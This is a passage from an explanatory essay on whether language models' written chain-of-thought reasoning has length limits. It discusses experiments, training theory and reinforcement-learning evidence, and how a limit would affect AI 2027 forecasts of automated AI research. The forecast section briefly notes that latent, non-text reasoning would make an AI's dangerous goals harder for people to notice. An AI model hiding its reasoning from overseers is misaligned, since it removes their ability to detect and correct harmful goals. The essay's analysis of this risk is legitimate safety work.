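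So the models did make real mistakes, and more tokens alone wouldn't have prevented them. But the experiment doesn't show that language models can't avoid such mistakes. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models struggled with River Crossing because they had seen few large examples in training, which would make it a failure of learning. All the models also date from early 2025 or before, so the puzzle sizes at which they collapsed are a poor guide to where current models would.

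### A million moves without an error

Five months later, a team from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin used a small language model to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs. The solution has 1,048,575 moves, and every one of them was correct. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, which doesn't write a long chain of thought before answering. Their method has three parts:

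1. **Splitting.** Each call to the model produces a single move. The prompt contains the general strategy, the current position of the discs and the previous move. The model gives the next move and the resulting position, which the software passes to the next call.
2. **Voting.** The software asks for the same move several times until one answer is ahead of every other by k votes. The team used k = 3.
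3. **Discarding suspect answers.** The software throws away any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or has the wrong format, and asks again. Answers of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones.

Voting works because it reduces errors much faster than it increases the cost. If the model gives the correct answer with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong one, which is the worst case, the correct answer wins the vote with probability

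1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

Suppose p is 99.9%. Without voting, the chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right is practically zero. With a lead of two votes, the chance is 35%, and with a lead of three it is 99.9%. A lead of five would be enough for a trillion moves. The lead needed grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the number of calls grows only slightly faster than the number of steps.

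Voting on complete solutions would work much worse. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000 moves, fewer than 1 in 20,000 attempts at 10,000 moves would be entirely correct, so a correct solution would almost never get enough votes to win.

Splitting also keeps the error rate from rising. When each call handled one move, the rate hardly changed as Meyerson and colleagues added discs. *LEAD* (2026), which tests a similar way of splitting the Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping, explains that discarding the history prevents errors from building up through the context. But a call that is given only the current position can't detect an earlier wrong move, so the software has to catch each error immediately.

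The method works only if someone knows how to divide the task into steps, and in this case the researchers also supplied the strategy. The correct answer to each step has to be more likely than any wrong one. Errors also have to be mostly independent, since voting can't correct a mistake the model makes every time. In a test on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, GPT-4.1-mini never got the same move wrong in two separate runs, but during the full run one difficult move took 18 rounds of voting.

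The Tower of Hanoi meets these conditions unusually well. In mathematical research, nobody can list the steps in advance, and two correct arguments may look completely different, so counting identical answers wouldn't work, but a proof checker such as Lean can catch errors. The million-move result refutes the general claim that a small error rate must stop a language model from completing a very long task, though it doesn't show that a single chain of thought can run for a million steps.

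### The Deterministic Horizon

Guo and colleagues claim that there is a limit at a much shorter length. In their main task, a model must put a list of 8, 12 or 16 items into a particular order by swapping neighbours. A puzzle's length is the smallest number of swaps that solves it. They tested twelve models, from small open ones to OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and found that accuracy fell below one half somewhere between 19 and 31 swaps, depending on the model. They call this point the deterministic horizon.

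On puzzles that needed more than 20 swaps, the models solved 17% to 42% by reasoning in text, and 76% to 94% when they could call a search program. Adding a sentence that encouraged longer reasoning raised accuracy by only 0.6 to 1.2 percentage points, while telling the models how many swaps they needed raised it by 3.6 to 6.9 points. Guo and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, on 5,000 solutions of the ideal length, and its accuracy rose by 0.9 points. They take this as support for an "architectural ceiling" that training can't raise.

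The evidence for a limit is weak. The researchers retrained only one model, with 8 billion parameters, and acknowledge that distinguishing limited capacity from insufficient training would take larger models and more data. They estimate that a single attention layer in a model the size of GPT-3 could pass on about 18,000 bits, while encoding the order of 16 items takes only 44. They therefore attribute the errors to attention spreading over more tokens as the chain grows. But the spreading they measured accounts for only about 11% of the rise in the error rate, and they didn't measure what caused the rest.

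The horizon also varies between models. It was 19 or 20 swaps for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and 28 for those with 70 or 72 billion. OpenAI's o3-mini had a longer horizon than the larger o3, at 31 swaps against 29, which Guo and colleagues attribute to o3-mini's way of reasoning. If a better way of reasoning can extend the horizon, architecture alone doesn't determine it. They ran o3 and o3-mini at medium effort, so both figures are lower bounds.

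An experiment described earlier also conflicts with the idea of a ceiling that applies to every transformer. The small transformers that He and colleagues trained could follow 128 rearrangements of five objects without error if they wrote down the order after each one. These were specialised models working with shorter lists, and they didn't have to choose the moves. But their success shows that the architecture doesn't prevent a transformer from tracking an arrangement for more than 31 steps.

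The large gap between the results with and without tools is weaker evidence about reasoning than it seems, because the search program finds the whole solution and the model only has to call it correctly and copy out the result. A limit of 8,192 tokens on visible output may also have cut off some of the longest attempts without tools, and Guo and colleagues didn't record how often this happened.

Guo and colleagues have described their result with varying confidence. Their slides for the ICML conference say that "Longer reasoning makes exact tasks worse, not better". The conference's lay summary of *The Deterministic Horizon* attributes the failures to "a basic limit" on how much exact information the models can track. The revised paper is more cautious. It says that the capacity bound rests on modelling assumptions, that the attention measurements don't establish the cause, and that longer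 reasoning isn't always counterproductive.

Accuracy in the experiment fell as the puzzles got longer, but it rose slightly when the prompt encouraged longer reasoning on the same puzzles. The experiment doesn't show that a longer chain makes the same puzzle harder, so it doesn't support the sentence on the slides.

Reliability is still a concern. In the fitted model for GPT-4o, accuracy drops below 95% after two or three steps and falls to 50% after 22. When a single mistake could do serious harm, the 50% point greatly overstates how long a chain can be trusted.

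### Getting simple questions right every time

Current models are much more accurate but still aren't fully consistent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. Kelly and colleagues asked each question six times and calculated how often a model would get all four variants right on four tries each, which means 16 correct answers in a row.

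| Model | Correct on a single try | All 16 answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

If every answer had the same independent chance of being wrong, the formula (1 − e)^T would give GPT-6.2 Astra only a 70% chance of 16 correct answers, and Claude Opus 5.5 a 23% chance. The real figures are much higher because a model that gets a question wrong once often gets it wrong again, so its errors fall on fewer questions than they would by chance. But errors were close to independent across the variants of a question, so failing one variant barely changed the model's chance of failing the next.

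Consistent errors limit how much voting can help. Averaged over the models, about half of the shortfall from a perfect score came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, which asking again can't fix. The other half came from questions that the model sometimes got right, where voting could help if the correct answer is the most common one.

More reasoning made the models more consistent. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its score for 16 correct answers rose from 63% to 81%. On questions about arithmetic, sorting and following exact rules, it rose from 55% to 98%. This is further evidence against the idea that longer reasoning makes exact work worse, but the tasks are short, so the result doesn't show what happens after thousands of steps.

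The same change raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score on questions about images only from 67% to 70%. Misread images accounted for 73% of all wrong answers in the study, and a chain of thought is little help if the model has misread the picture. The scores overstate how often models fail at simple tasks, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong.

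## Whether training finds the algorithms that the theory allows

A model can also fail on long problems because it learned a method that works only on short ones. The proofs about chain of thought show only that suitable parameters exist. Developers look for them by gradient descent, which makes a series of small changes to the parameters to improve results on the training examples. Many sets of parameters can do equally well on those examples but behave differently on other inputs.

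Suppose developers train a model to find the parity of strings of up to 30 bits, using a chain of thought that records the running parity after each bit. At every step, the model has to find its place in the input. It could learn a method that works at any length, or 30 separate rules, one for each position. Both fit the training data perfectly, but the separate rules give no way to find the 31st bit. Length generalisation means success on inputs longer than those in training.

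In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) found that transformers with 25 million parameters that learned parity on short strings with a standard chain of thought failed on longer ones. Models with the same architecture that learned to write the chain differently still worked at twice the training length. The architecture could therefore express a method that works on the longer strings, but the models didn't learn it from the standard examples.

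### A barrier for ordinary chains of thought

Kraus and colleagues explain these failures with C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs count symbols in a text and compare the counts. If a C-RASP program can do a task, an idealised learner that favours simple transformers, like the one Jiang and colleagues studied, eventually finds a transformer that also works on longer inputs. Real training seems to follow the same pattern, since transformers tend to fail on longer inputs when no C-RASP program can do the task.

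In their main negative theorem, Kraus and colleagues prove that C-RASP programs with a fixed vocabulary and a standard positional encoding can't get beyond TC0, even with a chain of thought. A chain of thought lets a transformer solve the A5 word problem in principle, but if TC0 and NC1 differ, the idealised learner can't be relied on to extend the method to longer lists, and it still fails on some longer tests however long the training examples become.

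Like many impossibility theorems, this one doesn't give the length at which failure begins, and it applies to an idealised learner rather than to gradient descent. It also doesn't rule out unusual designs, since the universal method of Jiang and colleagues relies on a custom positional encoding that nobody has yet used in a language model.

### Signposts and records of changes

A transformer that imitates a Turing machine has to find a particular cell of the tape and then the last symbol written there. Neither skill extends reliably to longer texts. Kraus and colleagues avoid both problems by changing what the model reads and writes.

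One method labels every cell with its own token, called a signpost, so that the input 1101 becomes 1 a 1 b 0 c 1 d. The model can find a cell by matching its label instead of working out its position. The chain also records changes, such as "cell c: 0 to 1", instead of just the new symbol. If cell c started at 0 and the chain contains three changes from 0 to 1 and two from 1 to 0, the cell now holds a 1. The model can work this out by counting the changes, without finding the most recent one.

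With these two modifications, the idealised learner can learn to imitate any Turing machine at every length, and the chain grows only in proportion to the machine's running time. However, longer problems need more signposts, so the vocabulary has to grow. A real model with a context window of N tokens would need only about N/2 signposts. Developers can train the model on all of them using short examples if the signposts start at a random point, so that one 30-bit string has signposts 1 to 30 and another has 17 to 46.

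In experiments on rearrangements of five objects, signposts alone let small transformers handle lists up to 1.7 times the training length, and adding the record of changes improved this further. Kraus and colleagues also tried the idea on three existing models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using ordinary numbers as signposts. Five worked examples in the prompt improved accuracy in most cases, especially on longer problems. These results are encouraging, but the tasks have obvious cells to label, and it is much less clear what the cells would be in a legal argument or a mathematical proof.

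### A proof about gradient descent

*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) replaces the idealised learner with gradient descent. The model is given the value of a and must follow a chain of instructions such as "b = p(a), c = q(b)", writing down the value of each variable in turn.

The proof covers two kinds of instruction. If every instruction is a rotation, which shifts all positions by the same amount, a model trained on chains of one and two steps also solves much longer ones, up to a length that grows as a power of the vocabulary size. If the instructions can be arbitrary rearrangements, the model solves chains only up to a constant multiple of the training length.

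The difference comes from how often a model can look at the wrong instruction during training and still get the right answer. Suppose the next instruction moves a ball from place 1 to place 2. Only one rotation of five places does that, so a model that looks at the wrong instruction usually gets the wrong answer, and gradient descent corrects it. But 24 of the 120 rearrangements of five objects move a ball from place 1 to place 2. A model can look at the wrong one of these and still be right, so it never learns to concentrate its attention fully. Longer texts contain more instructions that can draw its attention away from the right one.

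Huang and colleagues prove that self-training can overcome this limitation. The model solves problems somewhat longer than those it has seen, trains on its own solutions, and can then solve problems twice as long. Ten rounds increase the length about a thousandfold, up to a maximum set by the size of the vocabulary. Tracking arbitrary rearrangements is as hard as any problem in NC1. Again assuming that TC0 and NC1 differ, their result is the first proof that gradient descent can teach a transformer to solve problems outside TC0.

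This result doesn't contradict the barrier found by Kraus and colleagues, because the vocabulary grows and every variable has its own name, which helps the model locate it. The other assumptions are restrictive too. The transformer has one layer and no positional encoding, most of its attention parameters stay fixed at zero, and the training data contain the correct value at every step. Nobody has a comparable proof for a deep model that learns from ordinary text.

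### When written reasoning helps a trained model

In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) of Harvard's Kempner Institute tested length generalisation on a much larger scale. They generated 23 million statements in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if", with formal proofs that settle whether each statement is true. They trained some models to write the proof before answering "true" or "false", and others to answer immediately. They trained the models on statements with proofs up to the median length and tested them on statements with longer proofs.

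Writing the proof helped on broad, shallow sets of statements, which were varied but needed relatively few steps, particularly in larger models, but it hurt on narrow, deep sets. The deepest set was based on the pigeonhole principle, which says that if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole contains at least two pigeons. Proofs of such statements can be exponentially long. On this set, a model with 7 billion parameters did up to 50 percentage points better when it answered immediately.

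The Kempner Institute's blog summary, *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), attributes this to long proofs diluting the information the model needs. But the paper's dilution theory comes from a one-layer transformer on a simpler task. In the logic experiments, a major problem was that models kept writing and never reached an answer. When they did answer, they generally made fewer mistakes than the models without proofs.

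The result is also weak evidence about current reasoning models, as Tong and colleagues acknowledge. They trained their models to copy the style of fixed proofs, without reinforcement learning, which could teach a model to stop in time or find a shorter argument. A model may also be able to answer true-or-false questions about a narrow family of statements with a shortcut, without working through a proof.

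Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought*, give a more general account of how a chain can both help and hurt. Their example is 7 × 26. A model that has practised only single-digit multiplication, multiplication by 10 and addition can answer it in four steps:

7 × 2 = 14, 10 × 14 = 140, 7 × 6 = 42, 140 + 42 = 182.

The chain helps by turning an unfamiliar question into familiar ones, but a mistake changes the later questions. If the model writes 7 × 2 = 16, it then calculates 10 × 16 and ends with the wrong answer, 202, even though every later step is correct.

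Zhang and colleagues prove that the expected error is at most the error the model would make on the last question if all the earlier answers were right, plus the error from arriving at a different last question. This second part can stay bounded, grow in proportion to the number of steps or grow exponentially, depending on how strongly each step magnifies earlier errors. If each of ten steps adds an error of 1 and halves the earlier errors, the total stays below 2. If each step doubles them instead, the total is 1,023. The theorem shows that errors don't always compound, but it doesn't establish which case applies to a particular model.

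### Pass@k and the case for sharpening

The training examples discussed so far contain the reasoning. Leading models also learn by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model writes its own chains of thought, software checks the final answers, and training makes the chains that reach correct answers more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it better at using what it already knows.

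Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. Suppose a base model (the model before reinforcement learning) solves one problem 20% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training raises the first figure to 90% but lowers the second to zero. Pass@1, the average score on a single try, rises from 11% to 45%. But with 256 tries, the base model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model solves only one.

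Roughly that pattern appeared in mathematics, programming and questions about images. Trained models did better on a single try, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of tries. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about nine percentage points at 128 tries. The base model could also solve nearly all the problems that a trained model could.

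A model given many tries might guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the chains for the hardest school mathematics problems that the base model had solved. They found at least one valid chain for 24 out of 25. They concluded that reinforcement learning shifts a model's probability towards solutions it could already write. Their paper was a runner-up for the NeurIPS best paper award.

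A base model that succeeds once in 256 tries is of little use to someone who can't tell which answer is right. But if a proof checker or a set of software tests can pick out the correct attempt, the model has a usable ability, though using it takes a lot of computation.

Sharpening results partly from how the training works. In a common method, the model tries each problem several times, and training rewards the attempts that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, they all equal the average, and the problem has no effect on the model's parameters. With eight attempts at a problem that the model solves once in 10,000 tries, this happens more than 99.9% of the time. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the model therefore learns least from the problems that most require new methods.

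### Evidence of new abilities

Other researchers found cases that sharpening doesn't easily explain. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model with 4 billion parameters fully solved none of the problems in one synthetic family, even with 128 tries at each. After reinforcement learning in stages, it solved all of them. The same paper cites an earlier project, ProRL, which trained a model for much longer than usual and extended what it could do on certain letter puzzles.

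*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) describes a test in which every step could be checked. A small transformer learned rules for shortening strings, such as replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". It then had to reduce long strings to a single letter within 256 tokens. On the hardest problems, applying one rule at a time took too many tokens, and the base model failed in all 1,024 tries.

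Reinforcement learning rewarded only the final letter. After several thousand rounds, the model began to combine rules, for instance replacing "bae" with "a" in one step. It reused these combinations on new problems and could then reliably solve the hardest ones within 16 tries. A model trained only on its own successful attempts picked up many more invalid shortcuts, because it also copied any bad steps in those attempts. Abdulsalam and colleagues got similar results with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits.

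This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can build procedures that were not in the training data. Whether it made new problems solvable depends on the token limit. The base model had already learned the basic rules, so it might have solved the hard problems with a higher limit. In that case, the training reduced the number of tokens needed to solve them.

### Where the dispute stood in late 2026

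To separate these effects, Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 publicly released models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters with the models they started from. Under limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change in scores came from finishing within the limit. On one group of problems where the trained models did better at 4,000 tokens, they scored 68% and their starting models scored 44%, but the starting models reached 80% when given 64,000 tokens.

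Where the starting models already had enough room, the gain came mainly from more often solving problems they could already solve sometimes. Newly solved problems, which the starting model got wrong in all eight tries, added at most 2.1 percentage points after subtracting those that only the starting model solved. Of 144 physics problems that only a trained model solved, 3.5% held up when Yang checked them. All 20 models had started from versions that could already reason at length, so the study doesn't cover how they first learned to do so.

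Smaller studies mostly agree. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a model solved only after training, and found that the base model could solve all of them within 64 tries. But it also found a modest improvement in reasoning after longer training. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026) followed a one-billion-parameter model through training and found no improvement in how well its internal vectors distinguished correct reasoning from mistakes. In *Flat-RLVR* (2026), a model given standard training newly solved 5.4% of problems but lost 6.3% of those the base model could solve. With a modified method, it gained 6.3% and lost only 2.8%, so the standard method causes at least some of the narrowing.

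This evidence suggests that the usual training on mathematics mostly sharpens methods the model already has, while longer or better-designed training can add new methods when the model already has the parts of those methods. None of these studies tested a leading company's largest models. The mathematical results of 2026 don't settle the question either, because they don't show what the same models could have done before reinforcement learning, given enough tries.

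### What size and training would change

The barrier that Kraus and colleagues proved applies to ordinary transformers of every fixed size, so adding parameters wouldn't remove it. Adding signposts would increase a model's size fairly little. A GPT-3-class model with a million-token window would need about 500,000 signposts, and their vectors would take about 6 billion parameters, or 3.5% of the model's total. Finding or writing training data that uses signposts well would be harder.

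A model's size affects how long a chain of reasoning it can learn to use. In the one-layer transformers that Tong and colleagues analysed, doubling the length of the vectors let a model that wrote out its reasoning learn tasks with four times the variety, but only about 1.4 times the depth. Doubling the depth would take vectors four times as long and roughly 16 times as many parameters. If larger models behaved similarly, lengthening their reasoning by increasing size alone would require far more parameters.

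More pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, can help even if the model stays the same size. The November 2026 part of *Physics of Language Models* reports that models with 8 billion parameters took a trillion tokens of pretraining to begin combining two facts without writing out the intermediate step. Teaching such skills after pretraining took about as much training as pretraining itself, so the paper recommends including examples of reasoning from early on.

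*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar dependence in chess models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters. The better a model predicted human moves after pretraining, the better it solved puzzles after reinforcement learning. On hard puzzles, reinforcement learning brought out correct moves that the model had almost never chosen, but it also reinforced some wrong ones. In the larger models, reinforcement learning hardly changed the share of puzzles solved within 16 tries, and extra pretraining often raised it more.

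Distillation, in which a model trains on chains written by a stronger one, gives the clearest evidence that size wasn't the obstacle. Yue and colleagues compared two versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model. The version trained on DeepSeek-R1's chains solved more problems than the base model at every number of tries, while the version trained by reinforcement learning did not. Cai and colleagues needed far less help from a teacher. In each of three rounds, they trained a model on worked solutions to about 20 problems at the edge of its ability and then used reinforcement learning. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this raised the share of problems solved within 256 tries by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Models of this size were therefore large enough to learn methods that reinforcement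 learning alone hadn't produced.

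## What a limit would do to forecasts like AI 2027

*AI 2027* depends on AI systems taking over AI research, so a limit on written reasoning would matter mainly if it delayed or prevented that. In the scenario, the leading American company has an AI by March 2027 that is better than its best software engineers. AI then speeds up research so much that superintelligence arrives before the end of the year.

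### How the scenario got its dates

Kokotajlo and colleagues predicted when the superhuman coder would arrive largely by extending a trend published in March 2025 by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes half the time. METR had found that the time horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

For the later steps, *AI 2027* estimates how long people would need and how much AI would speed up the work. For example, it estimates that people would need 19 years to get from an AI as good as the best researchers to a vastly better one, and that a 25-fold speedup would cut this to months. In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, the programmer Lunt objects that both numbers are guesses. That is fair, but it doesn't show whether they are too high or too low.

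The year 2027 was the authors' single most likely year. Their medians, the dates by which they thought the chance was 50%, were later because progress could take much longer than expected but not much less time. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the group started writing.

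In AI 2027, the company switches to latent reasoning in March 2027 because written tokens carry limited information. Thousands of AI research agents help make it work, and the superhuman coder is the first model to use it.

Kokotajlo and colleagues don't treat latent reasoning as a requirement for automating research, since they say the first AIs to do it may still think mostly in ordinary text. In that case, they expect people to notice dangerous goals more easily and their scenario to be more optimistic.

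### From a time horizon to a date

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind *AI 2027*, replaced its original calculations with the AI Futures Model. This model forecasts the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. Its original method has four steps:

1. Estimate effective compute, which is the computation used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of the training software.
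2. Use METR's results to estimate how the time horizon grows with effective compute.
3. Choose the time horizon that an Automated Coder would need, and read off the effective compute that corresponds to it.
4. Project when developers will reach that amount, allowing for AI's own contribution to research.

A limit on written reasoning could affect the second step by making each doubling of the horizon take more compute than the last. Suppose effective compute grows 13-fold per year and the horizon doubles every four months. Each doubling then takes about 2.4 times as much effective compute. If longer tasks needed enough extra reasoning to raise that factor to 5.5, the horizon would double every eight months.

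A limit could also affect the third step. A coding AI might have to handle far longer tasks than forecasters assume before it could replace a company's engineers. Or the length of the tasks it can handle might level off below what is required, and then no amount of compute would be enough.

### One example with and without a ceiling

The model's requirement is a minimum 80% horizon, the length of task that an AI completes 80% of the time. Suppose this horizon was one hour at the start of 2026, doubles every four months and has to reach about 2,000 hours, or a year of full-time work. The doubling time and the requirement are Kokotajlo's estimates from early 2026, and the starting point is a round number for illustration. The horizon has to double 11 times, since 2¹¹ is 2,048.

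| Assumption | Time needed | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| No ceiling, and each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 27 months | April 2028 |
| No ceiling, and the doubling time stays at 4 months | 44 months | September 2029 |
| The doubling time rises to 7 months from January 2027 | 68 months | September 2031 |
| The requirement is 125 years of work instead of one | 72 months | January 2032 |
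| Each doubling takes 10% more time than the last | 74 months | March 2032 |
| The horizon levels off at 500 hours | – | never |

*METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 forum post, found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.5 months and predicted that the doubling time would return to its earlier seven months in 2026 or 2027, because reinforcement learning's share of training compute had started small and can't keep rising quickly for long. The 125-year requirement was Lifland's estimate in the first version of the AI Futures Model.

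The result depends heavily on whether successive doublings get faster or slower. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a February 2026 research note by Thomas Kwa, reports that changing this one parameter can move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049 in the AI Futures Model. Kwa thinks the time horizon is too poorly defined to settle the parameter's value.

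The AI Futures Project assumes that each doubling of the horizon takes less time than the last. Its reason is that an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling would never reach. In the first row of the table, the horizon would become infinite after 40 months. A physicist commenting on the project's December post replied that an AI could be superhuman with a finite horizon, as chess programs are. Kokotajlo agreed that the performance of both AIs and people eventually levels off with more time, but said that the argument can be adjusted for this and still lead to the same conclusion.

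A plateau would be hard to detect in advance. If the horizon followed an S-shaped curve with a ceiling of 500 hours, it would be at 57 hours after two years, compared with 64 if there were no ceiling. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that plausible errors in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling times by less than 10%.

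Mistakes in long chains could delay the date even if the horizon kept doubling. If errors came at a constant rate, a model that could complete 2,000-hour tasks 80% of the time would complete only 90-hour tasks 99% of the time. An Automated Coder that had to be 99% reliable would therefore need about 4.5 more doublings, which would take 18 months at the same pace.

### Why the forecasts moved

The December 2025 model put full coding automation roughly three to five years later than the scenario had. Kokotajlo's median was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. The dates were later mainly because the new model assumed AI would speed up research less before it could do all the coding.

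Some news reports treated this as a retreat from a prediction of 2027. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that their median forecasts were already later than 2027 when the scenario came out, and had shifted gradually.

A few months later, the forecasts moved earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave mid 2028 for Kokotajlo and mid 2030 for Lifland. METR had released a new version of its measurements, and models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had kept to the faster trend. Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland cut it to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the required 80% horizon from three years of work to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In the example above, the shorter doubling time makes the date about 16 months earlier, and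 the lower requirement makes it another six months earlier.

In August 2026, the dates moved slightly earlier again. The AI Futures Project had added two methods that don't use time horizons. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue, and the other extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that the Automated Coder corresponded to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. All three methods gave similar dates.

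In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), the group also compared the scenario with events and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised the figure to about 75%. The slower pace could have many causes, so it doesn't specifically indicate a limit on reasoning.

The largest change came on 10 November. Until then, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. This system would be stronger than the Automated Coder and could replace all of a company's human researchers. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

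They changed their minds mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than in the scenario. Even in their most aggressive forecast from August, they had put the chance of this below 4%.

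None of the reasons given for these revisions was a limit on chain-of-thought reasoning. In August, Lifland did allow extra time for unknown flaws in the model and for shortages of training data. Brendan Halstead, another forecaster, allowed for unknown "serial bottlenecks", but these are steps in the research process that must happen in order, not steps in a model's reasoning.

The forecasts include some effects of such a limit. The leading models that METR has tested since late 2024 reason in text, so if written reasoning takes a lot of compute, is unreliable or is hard to learn, that has already slowed the trend METR measures. The forecasts would be wrong if these problems got much worse on longer tasks.

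### The sigmoid fit

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue that METR's data fit a plateau about as well as endless doubling. They fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises quickly and then levels off, to the horizons of 15 leading models released up to November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth starts to slow, is 6 June 2025.

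The sigmoid's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential curve. But Ge and colleagues chose the sigmoid to minimise this error, which depends mostly on the few models with the longest horizons, whereas METR fitted its curve to the logarithms of the horizons. They acknowledge that the two figures aren't directly comparable, and say they aren't offering a rigorous forecast of their own.

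This simple fit has since failed. It put the inflection point in June 2025, where a sigmoid is at half its final height, so it implied that the horizon would never rise above twice its level that month. Doubling every four months would multiply the horizon by about 19 by November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update, which added much longer tasks, found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

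Ge and colleagues' other model, which concerns chain of thought, is harder to dismiss. It treats an AI model's horizon as the product of its basic ability and a boost from reasoning, each following its own sigmoid. In their fit, basic ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, just after the first reasoning models appeared, and the boost from reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. Growth can look exponential for years if a new technology takes off whenever an old one levels off, but it would stop without another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning.

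This model's forecast began to differ from METR's only in July 2026, so a few months of data are a weak test of it. The idea that reasoning produced a one-time jump also has some support from Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of ability and attributed it to reasoning models.

Time horizons are also an uneven scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Increasing the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the fast early growth may have come from moving through this easier range.

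Time horizons also depend on the type of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with METR's tasks, horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, and two or three times shorter on typical internal work at AI companies. In METR's November update, models also did worse on tasks that require judgment, and METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. If progress levels off, it may do so first on such work, where reinforcement learning has no automatic check to learn from. That would be a limit on what models learn in training, and longer chains of thought wouldn't remove it.

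### Lunt's case for a plateau

Lunt predicts that by the end of 2027, people will broadly accept that language models are reaching a plateau. The argument rests on a distinction between shallow thinking, such as recall and step-by-step logic, and deep thinking, in which the unconscious mind makes a new and useful connection. Lunt thinks language models are good only at shallow thinking, and gives three architectural reasons:

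- **They are too wide.** GPT-3 has 96 layers but up to 49,152 units in a layer. Lunt thinks that such a network can memorise many separate patterns instead of forming one general idea.
- **They are too linear.** Information goes through the layers once, so the model can't go back to an earlier layer and try another path.
- **They lose their state.** Lunt compares writing a token to thinking for ten seconds, writing down one word and then forgetting everything else.

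Lunt gives the stopping time of 27 in the Collatz problem as an example of something a model can't work out in a single pass. The stopping time is the number of steps it takes to reach 1 if you halve a number when it is even and otherwise triple it and add one. Starting from 27, this takes 111 steps, which is more than the number of layers in GPT-3. A model that writes down each number can do it easily, and can also backtrack in text.

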